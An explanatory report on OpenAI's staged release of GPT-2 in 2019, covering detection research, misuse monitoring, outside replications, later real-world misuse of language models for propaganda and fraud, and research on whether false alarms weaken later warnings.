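A real adversary would also make detection harder. They could fine-tune GPT-2, which OpenAI found lowered detection accuracy, or generate many texts and post only those that a detector missed. They could also change the sampling method, the rule for picking each next word. OpenAI found that accuracy depended heavily on this method, though detectors trained on text from several methods were more reliable.

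Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to identify as machine-written, but training a detector on that text made it more accurate and robust. OpenAI expected detection to become more difficult as models grew.

OpenAI published its detector even though this would help adversaries evade it. The company recommended combining detection software with human judgement, public education and metadata (information about a post other than its words). That advice fits Rao's point about spam filters, and means better text detectors would not solve the problem on their own.

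### Did OpenAI see anyone misusing it?

Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers. The lowest tier included people with little skill or money, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier included people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a spam generator. The top tier included what security researchers call advanced persistent threats, skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

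OpenAI monitored public online forums of the kind where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code or instructions for this, and no instance of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the discussion had died down by the May release and that the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The researchers attributed the interest to the press coverage in February, so OpenAI's own announcement may have prompted some of the discussion it was monitoring for. They concluded that the two lower tiers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought.

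This is useful evidence about amateurs, because OpenAI would have had a fair chance of noticing if people had been selling GPT-2 spam kits on public forums.

OpenAI mainly monitored places where the least capable people would be, so it could learn very little about the top tier. A state propaganda agency has no need to ask for help on a public forum, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups are hard to observe. Yet Howard and Anandkumar had both worried about state propaganda in February.

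Successful misuse might also have gone undetected. An astroturfing campaign of the kind Zelikman feared would have worked best if nobody recognised its comments as machine-written, and the detection research suggests they could have been hard to recognise.

OpenAI could also observe only how people used the smaller versions, since it had not yet released the full one, and the 774M version had been available only since August. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent, so a lack of misuse of the weaker versions was limited evidence about the strongest. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse", which accurately described what it had seen but did not establish that no misuse had occurred.

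### Why did OpenAI release the full model?

In November OpenAI said the Cornell scores made it more inclined to release the full version, because readers found that model's output only slightly more credible than that of the 774M version, which was already public. It also cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse. It hoped the release would help researchers detect GPT-2's output, and it wanted to complete its test case of a staged release.

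The argument from credibility is reasonable but incomplete. Releasing a model slightly better than one the public already has adds little danger, but OpenAI had created that situation itself by releasing the 774M version in August. That release accounted for 0.65 of the 0.84 points by which the credibility score rose between the 355M version and the full one, and the October survey came too late to inform it. A developer that compares each version only with the one before it can release a much more capable model in small steps without ever asking whether the total increase is acceptable.

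OpenAI had also read the evidence on credibility differently in August, when it announced the 774M release. In that post, it said that Cornell's first survey and research from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In the latter research, a system called Grover had written news that could seem more plausible than human propaganda. The two positions are compatible, since a model can be worryingly convincing and still be little more harmful than what is already available. But OpenAI never said what credibility score would have stopped a release.

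OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version might change its plans. The Middlebury team did find that extremists could adapt GPT-2, but OpenAI still released the full model. Presumably it gave more weight to having seen no attempts at misuse than to a demonstration that misuse was possible. That is defensible, but it made the decision depend heavily on monitoring that could not detect the most capable adversaries.

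The detection argument is somewhat stronger than it looks. Outsiders could already train a detector on the samples of the full model's output that OpenAI had published in May. With the weights, they could also fine-tune the model or change its sampling method, as a serious adversary would, and see whether the detector still worked.

### Which findings depended on withholding the model?

Neither Cornell's first survey nor the basic Middlebury finding depended on OpenAI withholding the full model. The survey used a public version of GPT-2. For the Middlebury experiment, anyone could fine-tune the released versions, and many more groups could have run it on the full model if OpenAI had released everything in February. The same is true of the research on bias. OpenAI tested GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious biases and published a summary of its limitations, but said its tests were not comprehensive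 and that the work needed more collaborators.

Wider access would probably have helped the detection research too. But withholding the model let OpenAI have a detector ready on the day of the full release, which may have been worth a short delay.

OpenAI had to release something to monitor for misuse, since people can't misuse a model they don't have. Staging the release had an advantage here, because OpenAI could have withheld the larger versions if the 355M version had set off a wave of spam. If it had released the full model in February, it couldn't have recalled it after seeing the same spam.

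Researchers could likewise have compared the full and 774M versions after a public release, but by then the result could not have affected OpenAI's decision. To get it beforehand, OpenAI had to let a few people test the full model while withholding it from everyone else. This would not have taken nine months. The October survey collected its responses in two days, although the researchers needed more time to prepare it and analyse the results.

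MIT Technology Review reported in August that OpenAI considered both staged release and research partnerships worth repeating. OpenAI was judging its own policy, but there is some support for its view, because the partners produced better evidence than the February announcement contained. Most of that evidence came from testing GPT-2, which outsiders could have done if the model had been public. The delay mainly gave OpenAI a chance to change its mind, which was worth less if someone else could build and publish the same model in the meantime.

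## Did withholding the model slow anyone down?

Withholding GPT-2 delayed the general public's access to a comparable model by about six months. On 22 August 2019, two students at Brown University published a copy that performed almost as well as the full version, so OpenAI's own release in November added little to what people could already download. Anyone able to train such a model faced a shorter delay, and possibly none.

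### Why OpenAI could not do it alone

Shevlane treats the months after the announcement as a test of whether AI researchers could coordinate. OpenAI controlled its own weights, but staged release would fail as soon as another capable group published an equivalent model, and he thinks the field was poorly organised to prevent that. In 2020 one large machine-learning conference, ICML, accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. More than half the papers had only academic authors, and universities have little power to stop their staff from publishing. Progress comes in small steps, so most of the methods for copying a model are already in print. Researchers also need papers, and OpenAI's warning made the riskiness of GPT-2 a new subject to write about.

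Computing power was the main expense in copying GPT-2, at roughly $25,000 to $50,000 by Shevlane's estimate, but Google had a programme that lent researchers its own AI chips, called TPUs, for free. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane that Google had a commercial motive. For a while it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on TPUs than on the chips of Google's rival Nvidia, and published papers advertised this.

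### The copies

Five groups announced models of GPT-2's size or larger between May and September.

| Date (2019) | Model | Computing | Compared with the full GPT-2 | What its makers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Grover (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI) | Google TPUs, partly on credits | Similar in size, better at fake news | Training code, detectors and smaller versions; the largest version to researchers on request, and to everyone in September |
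| June | Connor Leahy's copy (Technical University of Munich) | Google TPUs, free, worth about $43,000 | Same size, far worse | No model |
| August | Megatron (Nvidia) | Nvidia's own chips | More than five times as large, at 8.3 billion parameters | Training code only |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2 (Brown University) | Google TPUs, free, worth about $50,000 for one model | Same size, slightly worse | The full model |
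| September | CTRL (Salesforce) | Google TPUs | Slightly larger, at 1.6 billion parameters, and easier to steer | The full model |

Grover, which was trained on news articles, let users specify a headline and a web address for the story they wanted. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought OpenAI was causing harm by keeping the larger versions of GPT-2 from researchers, who needed them to develop defences. He held back the largest Grover mainly because some colleagues considered such models dangerous and he did not want to annoy them, but he sent it to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. His team also published all the code needed to train a model like GPT-2, which OpenAI had not done.

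Leahy, an undergraduate, announced in June that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He assumed OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed, and its air of mystery attracted him. He told Shevlane it was "much cooler to do something scary". He had never worked with this type of network or with TPUs before, and the project took him about 200 hours.

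By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, using Russia's disinformation during its annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy became more worried but still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who told him that releasing this particular model would probably do little harm. Shlegeris was concerned about later, more powerful systems, whose developers would need to feel free to take their time before release. He saw OpenAI's delay as an early step towards making that customary, and Leahy did not want to become famous as the first person to break the custom.

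Leahy's copy also turned out to be poor. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) reported a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, far worse than the full GPT-2's 8.6 and slightly worse than the 99 of the best system before GPT-2. He had made several mistakes in his first evaluation, such as letting training text into the test, and he now doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld it, partly because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better model.

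Leahy's restraint therefore kept very little from the public. His failure is more informative, because he had at least as much computing power as OpenAI and still fell far short. A New York University academic had said that one person with enough computing could reproduce the results "within a month or two". That estimate now looked optimistic for a beginner, though Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and might have fixed the rest with another month and more money.

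Nvidia's Megatron was much larger than GPT-2, but Nvidia published only its training code. The code made it easy for anyone with enough Nvidia chips to build a similar model. Nvidia sells those chips, so it had more to gain from publishing the code than the weights.

Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released the first public model that roughly matched the full GPT-2. They adapted Grover's training code and collected their own web pages from Reddit links. On standard prediction tests, their model generally scored between OpenAI's 774M version and the full one. *OpenGPT-2* pointed out that the two were master's students with no experience of language modelling, and concluded that an "overwhelning number of interested parties" could do the same. It also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed one.

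The students had more help than this suggests. Google's programme did not give them computing power when they applied through its website. They got it only after finding someone at Brown who knew the head of the team. They used about $500,000 worth of computing power to train ten models, and the first was the best. Their post originally gave that figure, but they removed it after a reader joked about having half a million dollars to spare. The $50,000 in the later text is the estimated cost of one successful run. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000 by training for more than a month on cheaper equipment. He may well be right, but only for someone who already knew which settings would work.

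Salesforce released CTRL in September. Users could ask it for text in a particular style, such as that of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Critics had said GPT-2 was of little use to propagandists because it was too hard to control. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI before publishing and asked users not to promote violence or hatred with the model, though it admitted the request had no legal force. Its researchers argued that voluntary restraint by scientists could not control misuse.

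Neither Salesforce nor the Brown students discussed their release plans with OpenAI's policy team. The students had emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and got no reply. OpenAI had been able to discuss Leahy's decision with him at length only because he had announced his plans publicly. The OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2 in November.

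### Did OpenAI spread caution or provoke copies?

OpenAI thought that other developers were following its example. "Coordination is difficult, but possible," it wrote on 20 August in its *GPT-2 6 month follow up*, noting that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. The Brown students released one two days later. But by then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most of them had evidently kept their models to themselves.

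Some developers said openly that they were following OpenAI. Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI product, wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for a paper on detection but did not release the model. The caution continued after OpenAI had released the full GPT-2. In 2020, Google and Microsoft announced larger language models without sharing the weights.

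Few of these developers seem to have been persuaded that GPT-2 was dangerous. AI21 said that people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but that it respected colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that the company had borrowed a lot from GPT-2, so it would have been unfair to release a large model first. According to Cameron, Nvidia kept Megatron's weights private to avoid bad publicity, and Microsoft withheld its 2020 model because of concerns about text generation. Cameron worked for OpenAI and had an interest in believing that its example had mattered. Shevlane could not interview the researchers behind several models that large companies withheld, and companies often have commercial reasons to keep an expensive model private. Still, spammers can't use a withheld model, whether the company withheld it out of courtesy, fear of the press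 or conviction.

By 2024, when he worked at Anthropic, another AI developer, Clark had come to think that OpenAI had also provoked people. He wrote in *Import AI 375* that the slow release had "spurred a greater interest" in building and publishing models like GPT-2, and named CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover. He suspected there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

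Some evidence supports this. Leahy said the mystique had attracted him, and the full title of the Brown post was *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. Clark was also criticising a policy he had helped to make, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failings. But he offered the claim as a suspicion, and commercial motives explain part of the same activity, since Google and Nvidia each wanted researchers to use its chips. OpenAI itself had expected other laboratories to publish similar models soon.

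An open release would also almost certainly have led to fewer replications, since people rarely spend $50,000 rebuilding something they can download for free. But such models would not have been scarcer, because publishing the weights in February would have given everyone the full GPT-2 six months before the Brown copy. The provocation matters more if it led people to build models better suited to misuse than GPT-2, as Grover and CTRL arguably were. Even then, it is hard to know whether Salesforce would have dropped its project on controllable text if GPT-2 had been public.

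### The falling cost of a copy

Clark also argued that nobody can control a technology that becomes so much cheaper so quickly. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and roughly calculated that the same job cost $250 in 2024. He also doubled both numbers to be conservative, which leaves the ratio at 200 to 1. Willison's figure of around $20, also from 2024, was for the smallest version of GPT-2, so it doesn't conflict with Clark's estimate for the full model.

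Later figures come from actual training runs. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published a small program for training a complete chatbot on rented chips. Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that 12 hours of training at about $24 an hour, or $288 in total, produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. By January 2026, matching GPT-2 took about three hours and cost $73, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quoted. Karpathy judged the match by a combined score on 22 tests. He put the original cost at about $43,000, based on 32 TPU chips running for a week, so the price had fallen about 600-fold in seven years. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy's longer account, attributes the fall to better chips, software, training methods and data.

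This average rate, a fall of about 2.5 times a year, gives an estimate of how long withholding could have worked if every other laboratory had cooperated. The cost would have dropped from $43,000 to about $17,000 after one year and to less than $3,000 after three, which a determined hobbyist could have paid. But the falling price made little difference during the nine-month delay in 2019. Free computing from Google and training code from the Grover team did much more to shorten it.

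### How much delay, and for whom?

Shevlane estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. The lower end roughly fits Grover, whose largest version was available by email from late May, and the upper end fits CTRL. The Brown release falls in between, at six months and a week. That was longer than the month or two Lipton had expected other laboratories to need to make the same kind of advance. After the Brown release, OpenAI withheld the full model for about ten more weeks, with much less practical effect.

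Withholding the model most clearly delayed people with little skill or money, who had to wait until someone published a finished model. A moderately skilled programmer could have tried to train one, but Leahy's experience suggests that a first attempt might well have failed even with free computing. That programmer could perhaps have obtained the largest Grover model in May by sending Zellers a plausible email. The dates of the public releases are well documented, so an estimated delay of three and a half to six months is fairly safe for these two groups.

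A government or a large criminal organisation could easily have paid for the computing and hired people who knew how to use it. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated groups could replicate the model whatever OpenAI decided, and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI was "largely unable" to find out how far other groups had got with replication, because laboratories keep unpublished work private. A state agency that started in February might have needed a few months, or might already have had something similar. There is no public record of when the first private copy existed.

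## Did the feared harms ever arrive?

People have now used language models for all four misuses OpenAI listed in February 2019, but mostly years later and with better models than GPT-2. The clearest case involving GPT-2 itself was a student's experiment, which he reported to the authorities. Among the later cases, the propaganda campaigns usually reached few people. The frauds may have cost victims a lot of money, though most of the figures come from the fraudsters.

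### Misleading news

OpenAI monitored GPT-2 in 2019 and found nobody using it to run a news campaign, so the evidence for this model comes from tests such as the Cornell surveys.

GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020, was better at this but still uneven. CSET tested it on the tasks of a disinformation writer and found that it was easier to control when the content was extreme, since its neutral headlines were less consistent with each other. The researchers also gave it headlines from The New York Times, The Epoch Times and Global Times and asked for articles in the style of each outlet, which it did not match especially accurately without human help.

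By the mid-2020s, propagandists could get machine-written articles onto real news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who produced long articles about African politics that typically praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Several African news sites published them, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he existed. The photograph used for him had appeared years earlier on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

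Few people followed the campaign on social media. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three others had almost none. OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, and put this one at the low end of 4 because news sites had published its articles. The rating reflects where the material appeared, not how many people read or believed it.

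The flood of fake news that experts most expected during elections did not come in the American campaign of 2024, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Viral falsehoods about vote counting and voting machines relied largely on older methods, such as written claims on social media and videos taken out of context. Paul Barrett of New York University said that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters". Rao had made a similar point about fake news in 2019.

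The American midterms of November 2026 were similar. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that Russia, Iran and others tried to influence voters, but American intelligence agencies judged their efforts minimal overall. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and 1,000 bots to push over 150,000 posts aimed at American, Israeli and French elections at once. Experts told CNA that some campaigns may not have come to light yet. One expert, Saifuddin Ahmed, worried less about changed votes than about a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure.

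### Impersonation

Clark has admitted that OpenAI had no experiment to support its prediction that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others online. Later evidence is much stronger, and some of it involves real victims.

In February 2026, OpenAI described a scheme in which scammers, probably based in Cambodia, approached fraud victims and offered to recover their money. The scammers posed as at least six fictitious law firms, as real attorneys and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They asked for upfront fees, such as 15% of the sum they promised to return. They used ChatGPT to draft messages in the style of a lawyer and to produce a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

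The FBI issued a public alert about the scam. The scammers' own messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. It is also hard to say how much of the loss to attribute to AI. The scammers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets, including into "American English". This helps a criminal who writes English badly, but a bilingual accomplice could have done the same. GPT-2 would have been little use to them because it translated poorly.

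Other people have used language models to invent identities. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who created fictional Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. They also had ChatGPT write code to automatically log in to their fake accounts. Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

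### Faked and abusive posts

The best evidence of misuse of GPT-2 itself concerns bot-written public comments. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss describes how he used the model in October 2019 to flood an American government website with comments. Weiss was a 21-year-old undergraduate. Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) reports that he had been studying how advocacy groups influence legislation and had learned how much they value public comments.

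Idaho wanted to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and the federal government had invited the public to comment. Weiss took 18,896 comments about similar proposals in other states, changed the place names to ones in Idaho, and fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on them. The model generated 179,034 different comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 he found most coherent and relevant.

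A simple program submitted Weiss's comments over four days from an ordinary laptop. The site seems to have blocked the laptop after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through IP addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss's comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that the government received, and some of Weiss's included invented personal histories, such as that of a social worker with over 35 years' experience.

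Weiss then asked people to tell his comments from the others. He used the answers of 108 people who had first passed a short test with more obvious fakes. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged 69% of the machine-written comments to be human, and 67% of the comments from other members of the public. When the comment period ended, Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew all his comments. He estimated that the whole operation, apart from the survey, would cost less than $100.

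Zelikman had feared this kind of astroturfing in 2019, and Weiss showed that it was possible with the one version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had never withheld. He still had to use some judgement, rejecting about half of the comments he read, but the Cornell researchers threw out a much larger share for their first survey. He thought a program could do most of the selection.

The experiment doesn't show that fake comments would have changed the decision on Medicaid. Agencies have to consider relevant comments, but no single comment obliges them to act in a particular way. People could also produce comments in bulk without a language model. More than 21 million of the 22 million comments in the 2017 net neutrality dispute showed signs of simple search-and-replace methods, in which a program swaps words in a template. GPT-2 mattered more for the variety of comments it could produce, which Zelikman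 had worried about, than for their number.

Schneier on Security's *Grassroots bot campaigns are coming* (2021) warned that GPT-3 would make it trivially easy to write large numbers of personal-sounding comments. OpenAI was changing its own expectations at about the same time. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had at first worried about long misleading articles and limited how much text GPT-3 could write at once. The limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be a bigger danger. It also found that people used the model to role-play racist fantasies more often than it had expected.

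By 2026 there were real campaigns of this sort. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader who had been under arrest in Argentina. Its members used ChatGPT to write articles about the case and then comments praising or supporting them. Their instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day. They also left complaints under Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music, because the magazine had covered Rudnev. Their Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most posts got fewer than ten reactions, though some articles reached regional news sites.

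Other campaigns had mixed or poor results. OpenAI compared posts from one batch that ChatGPT wrote for a network linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda outlet. Some had tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the popularity of the posting accounts seemed to explain most of the difference. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gave the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale to a group of accounts it called "Tech and Tariffs", which stayed on one platform and did not reach a wider audience.

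OpenAI has an interest in saying that its product made little difference to propagandists, and it can see only the campaigns that use its models. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor them.

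### Spam and phishing

OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 had turned up only forum discussion of spam and phishing. With GPT-3, the company could watch what people did, because customers used the model through its servers. By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products.

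OpenAI's later reports regularly covered scams. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases, including comment spam that seemed to come from the Philippines, deceptive employment schemes and a probable "task scam" from Cambodia, in which victims pay for access to money they think they have earned.

A more elaborate scam in the February 2026 report targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers advertised a fake dating service, and a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men to human operators on Telegram, a messaging app. The operators used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victims to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own records suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not check this figure.

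OpenAI also found ChatGPT users, probably in China, drafting emails to American state officials and policy analysts. The emails offered well-paid consulting work and resembled messages that foreign intelligence services use to approach possible recruits. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the emails, and found no sign that anyone had replied.

These cases confirm that scammers find language models useful. But OpenAI worried in 2019 that the models would lower the cost of deception, and a count of banned accounts doesn't measure how many more people a scammer can deceive in a day by using one. The Indonesian scam also relied on targeted advertisements, which OpenAI thought were a key reason people responded.

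### The harm that OpenAI did not list

Clark wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had missed what had probably been the most disruptive use of language models, which was producing low-grade text to make money online. A website can earn money from visitors even if its pages aren't worth reading, so its owner has a reason to fill them as cheaply as possible.

Some of these harms may have started early. In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 500 million English web pages. The pages it rated most likely to be machine-written included sites selling essays to students, machine translations and strings of keywords meant to attract search engines. The share of low-quality pages jumped at the beginning of 2019, and the researchers suggested better text generators as one possible reason.

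GPT-2 is unlikely to have caused that jump. OpenAI didn't release even the smallest version until mid-February, and people would have needed time to put it to use. The detector also picked up bad writing in general. Bahri and colleagues found that its scores matched human ratings of language quality fairly well, which made it useful for finding poor pages but much less useful for identifying who or what wrote them. They noted that the essay sites might have used older kinds of software.

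*Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) collected strange substitutes for standard terms in published scientific papers, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Many came from one Elsevier journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, whose median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. The GPT-2 detector flagged unusually many of the journal's abstracts as synthetic.

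Cabanac and colleagues suspected advanced language models but said they had no definitive proof. Free websites that reword text produce the same sort of gibberish, and the researchers believed that some authors had used them to pad their papers. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), a later summary of the work, reported that the detector had screened 140,000 abstracts and found high concentrations of flagged abstracts among Elsevier's 2021 publications. It was more confident, treating this as evidence that people were using neural networks to publish nonsense. But the detector's examples of human writing were web pages, so its results on scientific abstracts, many by people writing in a second language, deserve some caution.

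### Clark's verdict on the predictions

Clark judged that "everything we listed here happened", though mostly with significantly better systems that came out much later. He thought the effects had been less significant than OpenAI expected, at least by 2024, and that "the internet still has integrity". He concluded that people who understand a technology can often foresee how others will misuse it, but are bad at predicting when the misuse will happen and how widespread and severe it will be.

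He blamed part of the error on OpenAI's staff imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, when few organisations had OpenAI's skills and money. Most people who might misuse a language model were waiting for something easier to use, and he thought the really annoying uses spread once anyone could type a request into a product like ChatGPT. That fits the 2026 cases, in which scammers asked ChatGPT to translate their messages and help with their accounts.

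Clark is a little generous to the original list. OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" these uses but did not say when they would come or how common they would be. A prediction that someone will eventually use a language model to write spam is hard to get wrong. The prediction's value in 2019 depended on timing, because OpenAI was deciding what to do with one particular model.

Evidence from the 2024 and 2026 elections suggests that his judgement on severity has held up well for propaganda. It is less secure for fraud, because a single scheme with hundreds of victims a month does serious harm, even if it does not threaten the internet as a whole, and because criminals have good reasons to hide what they earn.

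### Could the precaution have prevented the harm?

When a precaution succeeds, it removes the evidence that it was needed, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. For example, programmers spent years before 2000 repairing software that stored years as two digits, and when little went wrong on 1 January, some people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

OpenAI's defenders could likewise argue that nobody found serious misuse of GPT-2 in 2019 because OpenAI had withheld the model. The paradox makes this explanation possible but isn't evidence for it, because nobody would have found serious misuse if the danger had been imaginary and the precaution pointless, either. Seeing what happens when the precaution ends helps distinguish the two explanations.

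The withholding ended quickly. Anyone could download a comparable model from August 2019 and the full GPT-2 from November. If withholding had been preventing widespread misuse, that misuse should have appeared soon afterwards. Instead, Clark and OpenAI both say the misuses came mainly with later systems. Withholding could explain why nobody misused the full model during the first six months or so, but not why so little misuse followed its release. It also didn't stop people from misusing the small version, which was good enough for Weiss's purposes.

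A weaker form of the argument is that OpenAI's warning gave people time to prepare. Some people probably became more suspicious of what they read online, and OpenAI had its detector ready by November. But the operators of at least one government website had not prepared. Eight months after the warning, the site accepted a thousand fake comments from a student's laptop. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, puzzles that keep bots out of websites, and these had existed since 2003.

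The paradox is more plausible for later models. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, first opened it to a small group of users, reviewed what they planned to do with it and cut off those who broke the rules. Before the 2024 election, sixteen American states passed laws on AI in campaigns, and OpenAI banned the use of its products for political campaigning. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University told Tuquero that all the attention "did matter". But after the 2026 midterms, Ahmed told CNA that it was still too early to say whether the safeguards had worked.

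When a developer runs a model on its own servers and blocks a scammer, it has a record of the attempt, which is at least some evidence about whether its fears were justified. It learns much less by withholding the model altogether, because then nobody can try to misuse it.

### Imaginary, mistimed or unobserved?

People who say GPT-2's feared harms never happened may mean that the harms were imaginary, that OpenAI expected them too soon, or that nobody saw them.

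All four of the feared harms have happened, and Weiss showed within the year that even the smallest GPT-2 could produce fake comments that passed as human. The critics of 2019 had a stronger case when they said that OpenAI had not shown GPT-2 itself to be dangerous. The model was capable of at least one of the misuses, but very few people seem to have wanted to use it that way.

The evidence best fits the view that OpenAI correctly predicted what people would do with language models but expected it too early, partly because it underestimated how much ease of use would matter. Better writing and translation probably mattered too, since a scammer has to keep up a convincing conversation for days.

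Some misuse of GPT-2 almost certainly went unobserved. The agency in Weiss's experiment might never have noticed his comments if he had not disclosed them. Unobserved misuse is more plausible for fake comments and filler text than for large-scale fraud, because victims complain, or for a successful fake news campaign, because people have to read it.

People can easily use the possibility of undetected harm to defend almost any failed prediction, since a lack of evidence can never count against a harm that nobody could see. Someone who believes that GPT-2 secretly did serious damage should be able to point to an effect, such as a regulation that fake comments helped change.

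## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

False alarms sometimes make people ignore later warnings, but less reliably than Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Most research on this cry-wolf effect concerns weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and everyone can soon see whether the storm came. Some studies have found that repeated false alarms lower people's trust and make them less likely to act, while others have found no change in behaviour. Very little of this research deals with a single warning that seems to come to nothing, as OpenAI's did in 2019.

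### Two hurricanes that missed

Later researchers usually trace the study of false alarms to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz and his book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). His laboratory experiments began with a simple threat and then added complications. He was mainly interested in fear, but emergency planners needed to know what people would do. A less frightened person may still follow instructions.

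In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina instead. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter began interviewing residents less than two weeks after Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) covers 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach, whom the researchers approached at the entrances of large shops.

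About 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase is weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect. It is more telling that 76% made the same choice both times. Asked about the next hurricane, 21% said they would stay. Of those, only a few blamed the earlier misses, and 81% had not left for either storm.

Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role in people's decisions, but she thought officials had lost a lot of credibility. About 6–8% of people named the governor's office as a reliable source, against 15–18% for the Weather Channel. The survey can't show that the false alarms caused the loss of credibility, since the researchers had not interviewed anyone before Bertha. But it suggests that people who distrust whoever issues a warning may still take the danger seriously if they can learn about it elsewhere.

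### Do more false alarms mean more tornado deaths?

Tornado warnings are more frequent, so the effect of repetition is easier to study. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. This proportion, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared false-alarm ratios with American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that a ratio higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

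That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on whether the victims had ignored a warning. They adjusted for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and for how early the warnings came, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that their model left out.

In May 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite timely warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the National Weather Service found that residents thought the sirens sounded too often and that many had become "desensitized or complacent" about them.

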